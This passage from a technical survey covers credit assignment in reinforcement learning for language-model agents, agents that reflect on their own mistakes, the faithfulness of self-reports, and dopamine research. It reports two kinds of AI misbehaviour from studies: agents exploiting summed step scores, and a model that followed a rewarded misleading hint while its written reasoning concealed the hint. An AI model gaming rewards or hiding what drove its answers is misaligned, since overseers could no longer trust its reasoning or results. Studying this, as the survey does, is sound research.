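A *process reward model* is a separate model that scores each step of an answer. It is trained on examples of good and bad steps. People can label these steps, or a program can, using the same kind of continuations as VinePPO. Math-Shepherd, an early automatic method, labels a step correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. Once trained, the model can score new steps without generating more continuations, so most of the work is in labeling steps or sampling continuations before the agent's own training begins.

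The scores also give the agent something new to exploit. Suppose the credit for a step includes the sum of all later step scores. A solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 then gets 1.9, while one with two steps scored 0.7 gets 1.4, even though the 0.1 probably marks a fatal mistake. Adding harmless steps also raises the sum. PURE, a method from 2025, uses the lowest later score instead, so the first solution gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.7. According to Zhang, this prevents a model from offsetting an error with high-scoring steps.

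A correct step isn't necessarily useful. Accurately copying a number from the question may deserve a high score for correctness without raising the chance of success. A process reward model that predicts how much each step changes that chance would avoid this problem, but the credit it assigns would still be a prediction.

Labels are harder to get for agents. Whether a web search was a good action depends on what it returns, and sampling continuations means running the environment again. AgentPRM therefore learns the value of each turn with temporal-difference updates. It reported eight times better sample efficiency than with labels from continuations, on tasks that included tool use and web navigation. SWEET-RL uses a critic only during training, and gives it information the agent won't have, such as the correct answer.

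### Masking part of the reasoning

Khandoga and colleagues use the model being trained to estimate which parts of its reasoning mattered. A program finds up to ten spans in an answer by looking for equations, calculations and sentence boundaries. It replaces one span at a time with meaningless padding of the same length and measures how much less likely the model's final answer becomes:

$$I(\text{span}) = \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{full reasoning}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning with span masked})$$

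The method then rescales the scores within each answer so that the most important span gets a weight of 4 and the least important 0.5. Tokens outside the spans keep a weight of 1. Each weight multiplies the whole-run advantage from DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, so an important span gets more credit in a correct answer and more blame in a wrong one.

One of their examples asks how many of 36 buffet dishes a man who avoids mango can eat. The table shows some of the spans, with weights calculated from the published scores on the assumption that masking lowered the answer's probability each time:

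| Span | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A sixth of 36 dishes is 6 | 806 | 4.0 |
| 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes with mango | 646 | 3.2 |
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 | 1.9 |
| There are 36 dishes in total | 172 | 0.8 |
| 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 | 0.5 |

(The scale is odd. A drop of 806 in log probability is implausibly large for a two-digit answer, so the published scores may use other units or cover more text than the number. The weights don't depend on the units.)

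The calculation in the first row deserves its weight, but a stock opening phrase gets almost four times the weight of the final subtraction. Khandoga and colleagues say the subtraction scores low because it is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. Another reason is that the next line of the answer repeats that he can eat 28 dishes. Masking either line leaves 28 visible in the other, so neither looks important, just as neither of two agents gets credit when both press a button that only one needed to press.

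They trained three models on GSM8K, with three repeats of each version. As controls, they also tried random weights and inverted weights, which favour the least important spans. The table gives test accuracy in percent and the added training time:

| Model | Whole-run credit | Masking | Random weights | Inverted weights | Extra time for masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 | 32% |
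| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 74% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 43% |

The gains were 0.8 to 1.1 points, and only the one for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant at the end of training. Random weights in the same range didn't help, so larger updates alone probably don't explain the gains. Inverted weights gave poor results, which suggests that the scores contain real information. On a set of programming problems, masking didn't consistently help. Khandoga and colleagues think this is because many parts of a program have to be right together, and their search for spans was designed for arithmetic.

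Their claim to have found harmful text is weaker. They call a span a distractor if masking it made the final answer more likely, which happened in 3.5% of spans. About three-quarters of the distractors came from wrong answers, which they take as a sign that wordy reasoning goes with failure. But 83% of all spans came from wrong answers, so distractors were rarer there (3.2% of spans, against 4.9% in correct answers). The score also measures support for the answer the model gave, so if that answer was wrong, a span that made it less likely may have supported the right one.

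Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that masking is an imperfect intervention, because padding never appears in the middle of a text during a model's original training. Masking also leaves all the later text in place. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a test that avoids both problems. The model replaces a sentence with a different one and continues from there, and the test compares its final answers with and without the original sentence. By this measure, sentences that make a plan or express doubt, for example by going back to try something else, matter more than sentences that calculate. Masking ranked calculations highest, but the two results are compatible, since a model that loses a calculation can usually redo it, while a different plan changes everything that follows. The test's score measures the distance between two sets of answers, so it shows how much a sentence changed the answers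 but not whether it improved them.

### Hindsight scoring by the model itself

The original version of Hindsight Credit Assignment trained a classifier to judge how likely an action was, given the outcome. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, have the language model do this instead. Their method, HCAPO, works as follows:

1. After a run, insert its successful final state into the model's prompt.
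2. Go back through the run and calculate how probable the model now finds each action it took, averaged over the action's tokens.
3. Divide each probability by the average for all the actions in the run, and limit how large or small the result can be.
4. Multiply this ratio by the discounted return, compare the product with those of the other runs in the group, and add the result to GRPO's advantage.

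In a successful run, the extra term can increase an action's credit but can't reduce it. The model scores existing text rather than generating more, so scoring takes only about 8.3% of training time.

Step 3 departs substantially from the original ratio, which divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability without hindsight. Suppose the model's probability of opening a search page is 0.95 with or without hindsight, while its probability of picking the right product is 0.2 without hindsight and 0.6 with it. The original ratios are 1 and 3, so only the choice of product matters. In a run with only these two actions, the average hindsight probability is 0.775, and HCAPO's ratios are about 1.23 for opening the page and 0.77 for picking the product. HCAPO gives higher ratios to actions that are predictable given the ending, which can include routine actions that are predictable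 anyway.

The method also does little to identify which actions to blame for a failure. If a failed run earns a reward of 0, multiplying that reward by the ratio gives every action a hindsight score of 0, so the scores can't separate the mistake from the good steps around it.

Tan and colleagues still report large gains. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three repeats. GiGPO is a rival method that compares actions taken from the same state in different runs.

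| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 |

With the larger model, HCAPO beats GRPO by 7.7 points on WebShop and 13.8 on ALFWorld. An optional step that spreads credit to neighbouring actions raises the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. Agents trained with HCAPO also took fewer steps on WebShop, averaging about 5.8 compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues copied the GRPO and GiGPO figures from earlier papers and matched their settings, which is weaker evidence than running all the methods side by side. GiGPO, which uses no hindsight prompt, comes within about a point of HCAPO in three of the four rows. Finer credit seems to help on these tasks, but the results give little reason to think hindsight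 in particular is responsible.

Credit assigned in hindsight can also penalize a sensible decision, since an action that failed may have been the best one available at the time. Most current methods don't take this into account. Zhang distinguishes an agent that chose badly despite having the information it needed from one that lacked the information or was acting to obtain it.

### Using sibling runs

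GRPO already produces several runs for each task, and they contain information about alternatives. Meng and Chen (2026), in *CRAFT*, reuse these sibling runs to give credit to individual tokens. Their method builds on self-distillation, in which a second copy of the model sees a hint, such as a description of a useful skill, and acts as a teacher. At each token position, CRAFT averages the advantages of the sibling runs, giving more weight to runs whose token the teacher prefers. It then subtracts the advantage of the run it is assessing:

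$$\text{credit}_i = \sum_{j \ne i} w_j\,\text{Adv}_j - \text{Adv}_i$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and a further formula maps the result to between −1 and 1. This adds almost no computation beyond the runs and teacher scores that self-distillation already requires.

However, siblings are rarely in the same situation at the same position. At token 500, one agent may be searching for a product while another is about to pay. Meng and Chen acknowledge this limitation. The estimate describes the group as a whole, and it matches the effect of changing one run only under an assumption that holds exactly at the first token and less well after that.

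The formulas as printed can also make a failed run's own token more likely. Suppose the run has an advantage of −1 and the weighted average of its siblings is +0.5. The difference of 1.5 becomes a credit close to 1, and the update raises the token's probability. Either the formula contains a sign error or this part of the method works differently from its description. The term's weight in training is at most 0.02, so the ordinary GRPO update probably outweighs it.

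On ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-3B, the complete method succeeded in 87.0% of tasks, and removing the sibling estimate lowered this to 84.2%. SDAR, which uses self-distillation without sibling credit, reached 84.4%, and adding only the sibling credit raised this to 86.3%. These results suggest that the estimate helps, although the SDAR figure comes from an earlier paper. Plain GRPO reached 75.0%, but it had no teacher with hints.

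### Restoring the state

Zhang sets out when a comparison between two actions measures a definite causal effect. The experimenter returns to the same state, runs the actual action $a$ in one branch and an alternative $a'$ in the other, and compares the rewards:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{run with } a) - R(\text{run with } a') \mid \text{same state, same rules afterwards}\big]$$

The state includes anything that can affect what happens next, such as files, web sessions and the model's internal state. "Same rules" means both branches use the same later policy, length limit, reward check and handling of randomness. If these conditions hold and both actions are possible in that state, the average difference over many pairs of branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$.

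The credit an action receives depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time after the search query it used, 60% after another sensible query and 10% with no query. The query's credit is 0.2 compared with the other query and 0.7 compared with no query. Both values are correct, so an action's credit has no definite value until someone specifies the alternative. Zhang therefore proposes that every paper state the alternative it uses, how it restores the state and what happens afterwards.

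### When the log hides the sign

Unless the state is restored, even a perfect record of the text may not show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the action $A$ always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1.

For a concrete case, suppose a website has two versions and the log doesn't record which one the agent saw. The agent uses the search box on version 1 and the menu on version 0. Every run succeeds. To find the effect of searching, we need to know what the other action would have done on each version, and the log contains no such cases. Two different worlds fit it equally well:

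| Version | Action taken | Reward | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | 1 | Menu would earn 0 | Menu would earn 1 |
| 0 | Menu | 1 | Search would earn 1 | Search would earn 0 |

In world 1, searching always works and the menu works half the time, so the average effect of searching instead of using the menu is $1 - \tfrac12 = +\tfrac12$. In world 2, searching works half the time and the menu always works, so the average effect is $\tfrac12 - 1 = -\tfrac12$. Collecting more logs would not distinguish the two worlds, because the logs would look the same in both.

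Logs can be enough under stricter conditions. Given the recorded state, no hidden factor can influence both the action and the result, and the agent must sometimes take each action in each state. Here the website version is such a hidden factor, and the agent never uses the menu on version 1. Someone who could reload version 1 could settle the question by trying the menu.

### Imagined alternatives

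The two results give a test for calling a method counterfactual: whether the alternative actually takes place, and from which state.

| Method | What it compares | Does an alternative take place? |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Success of new continuations before and after a step | Yes, from the same text |
| Process reward model | Predicted scores of steps | No, although its labels may come from real continuations |
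| Masking | Probability of the same answer with and without a span | Only in part: the model reads altered text but writes nothing new |
| HCAPO | Probabilities of the actions taken, given the ending | No |
| CRAFT | Results of sibling runs | Yes, but usually from a different state |

The workshop paper *Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Policy Optimization* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, 2026) presents the masking method. Masking does intervene on the text, but it measures how much a fixed answer depends on a fixed passage, not what the model would have answered if it had never written that passage.

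Tan and colleagues call HCAPO's ratio a "causal filter". Zhang says that the model generates alternative continuations for each turn, but in Tan and colleagues' procedure it only re-scores the actions it took. The objection would hold even if the model did generate alternatives. It would have to guess from the website log whether the menu works on version 1. If it guessed that the menu works, it would give searching no credit on that version, which is right in world 2 but wrong in world 1, where the menu would have failed and searching deserves a credit of 1.

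Such guesses can still be useful for training, because a model may have learned a lot about how websites usually work. Zhang calls these guesses model-relative counterfactuals and recommends checking them against real branches. For a sample of turns, the experimenter would restore the state, run the alternative and compare the real outcome with the imagined one.

Even a comparison that restores the same state before each branch usually averages over chance, so it measures the effect of an intervention rather than a strict counterfactual. Zhang notes that using the same random draws in both branches can change the variance of the estimate but not its average.

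### Matched budgets and whole-run credit

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to July 2026 and audits the full text of 42. These aren't a random sample, so the counts describe only the audited papers:

| What the paper reports | Number out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a matching whole-run method | 40 |
| A test that removes or changes the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and computing budget for all methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
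| The added cost of the credit method as a number | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Fewer than half of the papers fully matched the budgets. A method that generates dozens of continuations to assess each answer uses a larger budget than one that doesn't, even if both get the same number of training runs. Baselines also vary between papers. For Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, Tan and colleagues list a GRPO success rate of 77.6% and Meng and Chen list 81.2%, a gap larger than many of the improvements that papers in this area report. Zhang declines to rank the methods for reasons like these.

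Whole-run credit is still competitive on short problems that have a reliable final check. Zhang lists GRPO among the candidates for GSM8K and MATH, and for any training with little computing power. The masking results fit this advice. Masking raised GSM8K scores by at most 1.1 points while adding 32–74% to training time, and it brought no consistent gain on code. VinePPO is a counterexample, since it beat GRPO on the same kind of mathematics in less time.

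On a fixed budget, a developer can generate either more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit. According to Zhang, no one has systematically tested which works better. Zhang expects precise credit to become worthwhile as runs get longer, and the larger gains on ALFWorld and WebShop are consistent with this. But tests of these methods have mostly used runs of 5 to 30 turns, while a software agent may take more than 100.

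## Agents that describe their own mistakes

A language model can write down what went wrong in a run and read that text before its next attempt. The text is a *reportable evaluation*, a judgement of a past action that the agent can state and use in later reasoning. (HCAPO, in the previous section, used the model's hindsight only to set training signals.)

### Reflexion

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built an early agent of this type. It works in a loop:

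1. A language model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, this is an answer key, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record, the score and its earlier reflections, then writes a new reflection.
4. The task starts again with the reflections in the model's prompt.

The model's weights never change. The agent usually keeps only its last one to three reflections, because the prompt has limited space.

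On ALFWorld's household tasks, a simple rule called for a reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. An agent that restarted without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven. The table gives results for GPT-4 on other tasks, in percent:

| Task | Without reflection | With Reflexion |
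|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA questions, source text supplied | 68 | 80 |
| HotpotQA questions, agent searches Wikipedia | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval programming, Python | 80 | 91 |
| MBPP programming, Python | 80 | 77 |
| Hard LeetCode programming, Python | 7.5 | 15 |

On HotpotQA, the agent learned after each attempt whether its answer was right, so it retried only the questions it had got wrong. Agents that simply retried, without reflection, solved none of their failed questions on later trials. Putting the record of the last attempt in the prompt improved accuracy, and adding a written reflection improved it by another 8 percentage points.

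For the programming tasks, the model wrote its own tests. On MBPP, about 16% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early. A weaker model solved 26% of HumanEval with or without Reflexion. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

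Researchers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that keeps at most three reflections and discards the oldest first. *ReTrace* (2026) applies a similar loop to a robot controlled by a model with fixed weights. One component diagnoses failed attempts and proposes corrections, then refines them based on the results of the next attempts.

### ECHO

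A failed run may contain information that is useful for a different task. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, use this in a method called ECHO. It adapts hindsight experience replay, an earlier reinforcement learning method that treats a run that missed its goal as a successful run towards wherever it ended up. ECHO goes further by having the model rewrite the run:

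1. The model summarizes the run and lists goals that it could have reached, or none.
2. For each goal, it writes a short set of steps that should reach it, leaving out detours.
3. The agent stores the steps under that goal. If it already has steps for the goal, it keeps the shorter version.

(The printed pseudocode stores new steps only if older ones exist, so its memory would never fill. This is presumably a slip.)

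In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. Reflexion generated advice to improve spatial awareness and act more precisely. ECHO instead stored directions to the star, which would help if a later task required reaching it.

Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in ten small grid worlds, each with four objects in four rooms. In each world, the agent received 16 requests to fetch an object, and everything returned to its starting place after each request. ECHO earned an average reward 80% higher than an agent with no memory between requests and 42% higher than the next best method. Reflexion's generic advice made no difference. ECHO's rule of keeping the shorter text explains little of its advantage, because adding the rule to a rival method helped only slightly.

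The results were different in a simulated office, where the agent had to answer 248 questions by contacting the right colleagues. Reflexion was the most accurate method, and ECHO was 4.6% behind. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory.

The rewritten runs are imagined alternatives, so they may not work. To check, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of them as instructions in the grid worlds, and it reached the goal 34 times. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps, and in the other four the agent didn't follow the instructions. The instructions were therefore mostly sound, but the model may not have understood why the original runs failed, since ECHO doesn't require it to.

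### When the text is gone

Reflexion and ECHO agents change only their stored text as they learn, so deleting that text restores the original policy. A mistake can also come back once the reflection about it is pushed out of memory by newer ones.

Training a model while it reads feedback doesn't necessarily teach it to do better without feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a large model criticize a smaller model's answers, and the smaller model then tried again. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts improved the second attempt but hardly affected the first. On a set of logic puzzles, first-attempt accuracy was 35%, compared with 37% for a model trained without any criticism.

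*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) compared keeping feedback in the prompt with training it into the weights. The experiment used nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved and allowed 2,750 attempts at each. Independent attempts without feedback found a solution in 41.5% of cases. An agent that kept the feedback from its earlier attempts in its prompt found one in 35.6%, and an agent that trained on the feedback after each batch of attempts found one in 53.2%. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts and then lost the oldest feedback, which may explain part of the difference.

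### Training written feedback into the weights

The method of Hübotter and colleagues, called SDPO, uses one model as both student and teacher. The student answers a question $x$ and receives feedback $f$, such as an error message or a successful answer from another attempt. The teacher is the same model with the feedback in its prompt. It doesn't write a new answer, but calculates how probable each token of the student's answer now is. The credit for a token $y_t$ is

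$$\text{Adv}_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. Suppose a program should list the numbers below $n$, but the student's version includes $n$, and the feedback points this out. If the feedback lowers the probability of the faulty token from 0.8 to 0.1, its credit is $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.1$. A token that remains equally probable gets 0. GRPO would penalize both equally.

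The formula resembles the hindsight ratio, but in that ratio, conditioning on a program's failure would make the faulty token more probable. SDPO prompts the teacher to solve the question correctly, which makes that token less probable.

On 131 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO raised it to 41.2%. The tests used for feedback during training were a random half of the tests used for the final score. SDPO still beat GRPO when it averaged the credit over all the tokens in an answer, so the gain came partly from the extra information and partly from locating the mistake. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

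The form of the feedback also affects how well the student learns. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, used a separate model as a critic. Showing the teacher a critique that followed the student's own steps produced accuracy 5.27 points higher than showing it a reference solution, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO. A reference solution differs from the student's answer in wording and approach, so using one discourages correct steps along with the wrong ones.

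In SDPO, the agent never states a judgement. Other methods train on written judgements or on the attempts that follow them:

| Method | Who writes the feedback | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | The test environment | Its original answer, with some tokens made more or less likely |
| Self-distillation from critiques (Song and colleagues) | A larger model | The revised answer, without seeing the critique |
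| Feedback modelling (Song and colleagues) | A larger model | The critique, alongside ordinary reward training |
| Experiential reinforcement learning | The agent | The successful second attempt, without seeing the reflection |
| Retrospection-only fine-tuning | The agent | Only its explanation of the run |

Song and colleagues' two methods both improved the model's first attempts. On the logic puzzles, self-distillation reached 80% and feedback modelling 88%. Gains in mathematics were smaller. On one set of 500 problems, GRPO reached 52.6%, self-distillation 54.8% and feedback modelling 56.7%. Giving the model a full critique worked better than telling it only whether its answer was right.

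Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent write its own reflection after a poor attempt and try again. The reflection earns whatever reward the second attempt earns. The agent also keeps successful reflections to draw on in later tasks. The table shows final rewards for Qwen3-4B on two grid puzzles and HotpotQA:

| Task | Ordinary training | Full method | No stored reflections | No written reflection |
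|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In the last column, the agent saw its first attempt and a generic instruction to do better. On Sokoban, this alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over ordinary training. On FrozenLake, it did worse than ordinary training, so the improvement there depended on the written reflection. Stored reflections can also hurt performance. Another model, Olmo3-7B, scored 0.20 on Sokoban with them and 0.24 without, and Shi and colleagues suspect that inaccurate early reflections made later ones worse.

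### Training only on explanations

Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, trained an agent only on its explanations of its own decisions. The agent tries to repair software, then explains an important decision, the evidence for or against it and any correction. Training makes the words of the explanation more likely but doesn't directly reward or penalize any action, and the agent never sees the explanation again.

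Light and colleagues' method raised Qwen3.5-4B's score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from 44.2% to 49.2% in 20 updates. GRPO took several times as long and reached 48.0% after 40 updates, a difference of only about six tasks. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO raised the score from 23.9% to 25.3%. Light and colleagues report 26.8% for their own method in the abstract but 29.0% in the main text.

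The researchers also checked whether training on explanations assigned credit to actions. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled each turn in a set of old runs as correct or incorrect. After ten updates on explanations, an average of 32% of the correct turns in a run had become more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. Nobody independently checked the labels, but the difference between the two methods suggests that learning to explain a mistake can make the mistake itself less likely.

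The content of the explanations also affected behaviour. With a prompt to explain how a successful run could have been more direct, the trained agent used 13.1% fewer turns than with the standard prompt, although nothing penalized long runs.

### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

Most of these agents learn from the environment that something went wrong. Without this information, an agent has to decide for itself whether its answer needs correcting. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then reviews them all, changing a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones and correcting a fifth of its wrong ones. It loses eight right answers and gains four, so its score falls to 76.

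Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems. Without written reflection, it solved 60% whether or not it ran tests. Reflecting without running tests lowered this to 52%, because the model edited programs that were already correct, and doing both raised it to 68%. Each change is only four problems. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found, on larger sets of reasoning questions, that asking models to review their own answers tended to lower accuracy. Some of the improvements in earlier work had depended on telling the model when to stop.

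Training can improve self-criticism. Song and colleagues took models that had learned to predict a larger model's critiques and had them criticize and revise their own answers. This helped more than rewarding self-criticism only for its results, but the improvement levelled off after a few rounds.

Light and colleagues found that their method reached 49.2% whether or not the agent saw the final verdict. But even without the verdict, the agent could see the results of tests it had run during the task, so it still had outside feedback.

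### Three kinds of report

An agent that improves after describing a mistake may have described the wrong one. Shinn and colleagues report a run in which the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Both objects were on desk 1. The agent picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and added that the lamp was on desk 1.

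On the next attempt, the agent went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, used the lamp and succeeded, so the order it had blamed wasn't the problem. The reflection probably helped because it also included the lamp's location, though one retry isn't enough to show that it helped at all.

A stated judgement can be related to a correction in three ways, and each needs a different test:

| Report | What makes it so | Experimental test |
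|---|---|---|
| Causes the correction | The next attempt depends on the text | Restart from the same state with the agent's report, with a report of equal length from an unrelated run, and with none. Behaviour should change in the direction the report describes. |
| Accurately describes the correction | The mistake or influence it names is the real one | Restore the state and change only the action it blames, or plant a known influence and see whether the report names it. |
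| Comes afterwards, with no link | Behaviour doesn't depend on the report, and the report doesn't depend on the real cause | Delete the report and see whether the correction remains. Then produce the same correction by a different cause and see whether the report stays the same. |

A report can both cause a correction and describe it accurately. The mug reflection may have caused one while misdescribing the mistake.

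The evidence that reports can cause corrections is fairly strong. Written reflections added 8 points to Reflexion's HotpotQA score beyond the gain from the record of the run alone, and replacing them with a generic instruction lowered all three scores in the table from Shi and colleagues. Neither result shows that the reflections were true. Rewarding a reflection when the next attempt succeeds encourages useful text, which could include a wrong diagnosis that happens to contain good advice.

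The accuracy of these descriptions is harder to establish. Zhang proved that readers may be unable to tell from a text log whether an action helped or hurt, and the proof also applies to an agent reading its own log. Light and colleagues warn against treating their agent's explanations as faithful accounts of its internal reasoning.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting an influence, because they then know the cause. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, both models usually left the hint out of the reasoning they wrote before answering.

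They also trained a model in settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The model learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in most settings its reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. Often it argued for the wrong answer on other grounds, even though it chose that answer because following the hint had been rewarded.

These tests show that stated reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer, but how often this happens may depend on the influence. A model can use a hint without mentioning it because a hint needs no working out. For a long calculation, the model may have to write down the steps, which makes the text more likely to show what led to the answer.

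### Reports of trained tendencies

Models can sometimes describe what training has done to them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. When asked about itself, a model trained only on examples of choosing the riskier gamble described itself as bold or risk-seeking, while a model trained on the cautious choices described itself as cautious. Models trained to write insecure code also reported this tendency to some extent.

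The opposite training sets matter because they show that the report changes with its cause. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues made the test more precise in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained models to weigh the features of a product or a home according to randomly chosen preferences, then asked them how much each feature mattered. The answers tracked the trained preferences and became more accurate when the models practiced reporting them.

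But neither experiment required the model to remember a particular run or judge a past action. The model learned from examples, without rewards and penalties. The same change in the weights could also produce both the risky choices and the word "bold", without the description affecting the choices. To test that, an experimenter could train the model to describe itself as cautious and see whether its choices changed.

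A model might also describe itself correctly by guessing from its own outputs, as an outside observer could. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by training one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first's. The first model predicted itself better, but only on simple tasks, which suggests that on those tasks it used information the second lacked.

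In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the activity pattern associated with a concept to a model's internal state, then asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models sometimes detected the change and named the concept before it had affected their visible text, but they missed it in most trials. An experimenter could test an agent's account of its mistakes in the same way, by altering the internal state that led to an error and checking whether the agent's explanation changed with it.

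## Felt regret and learning without awareness in humans and animals

People who make a bad choice may change their behaviour, compare the result with the option they passed up, feel regret and describe the mistake to someone else. In healthy adults these responses usually happen together. Researchers have separated some of them by studying people with brain damage and by flashing cues too briefly for anyone to see. Animals can't report their feelings, so researchers study their behaviour and brain activity instead.

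### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons release in brief bursts. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons with the temporal-difference error. An unexpected drop of juice set off a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a cue preceded the juice, the cue set off the burst instead of the juice. If the juice did not arrive, the neurons' activity dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

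The error $\delta$ follows the same pattern. Juice worth 1 gives an error of +1 if the monkey expects nothing and 0 if it expects the juice. If the monkey expects juice and gets none, the error is −1. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual conclusion that the bursts carry the value of the reward and that this value transfers to the cue during learning. Recordings support this conclusion and, according to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, so do experiments that switch dopamine neurons on or off with light.

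### Searching backwards from a reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that learning starts from the reward instead. When a reward arrives, the animal checks its memory for what came before it. If a cue has preceded rewards more often than chance would explain, the animal treats it as a likely cause. In their model, ANCCR, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

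The forward and backward probabilities can be very different. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, food follows 10 of the tones, and food never comes without a tone. The chance of food after a tone is 10%, but the chance that a tone came before the food is 100%. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$P(\text{food after tone}) = P(\text{tone before food}) \times \frac{\text{number of foods}}{\text{number of tones}} = 1 \times \frac{10}{100} = 0.1$$

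The backward probability resembles the hindsight distribution but concerns cues instead of the agent's actions. Like Synthetic Returns, it can't on its own distinguish a cause from something that always accompanies that cause.

Both theories predict that a cue will produce more dopamine after training, so Jeong and colleagues designed 11 tests for which the theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice, an area where the evidence for prediction errors had been strongest. The table shows seven of the tests.

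| Test | Prediction error | Backward search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mice get sugar water at random times | Response to sugar falls with experience | It rises | It rose in every mouse |
| The wait since the last drop was longer than usual | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay between cue and reward grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue shrinks | Little change | No significant change |
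| Rewards stop | Response to the cue disappears when the mouse stops licking in anticipation | It remains | It remained |
| A second cue sounds before the first cue's reward arrives | Dopamine drops | A weaker rise | A weaker rise |
| Two cues in a row precede the reward | Response to the later cue grows first | Both grow together | Both grew together |
| Light suppresses dopamine from the second cue until the reward | Mice don't learn | Mice learn, but more slowly | Every mouse learned |

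The sixth row covers a test of whether value moves back one link at a time, as it did in the three-state chain. That would produce a delay between the two cues, but the mice showed none.

All 11 results favoured the backward model. However, the predictions in the second column depend on how the mouse divides time into states, which nobody can observe directly. Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions and acknowledge that they can't rule out other assumptions that would make the prediction-error theory fit the results.

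### Replies up to 2026

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the backward theory with extra rewards. Mice first learned that an odour often preceded a reward. One group then received extra rewards without warning, while another received extra rewards preceded by a different odour. The first odour still predicted reward as well as before.

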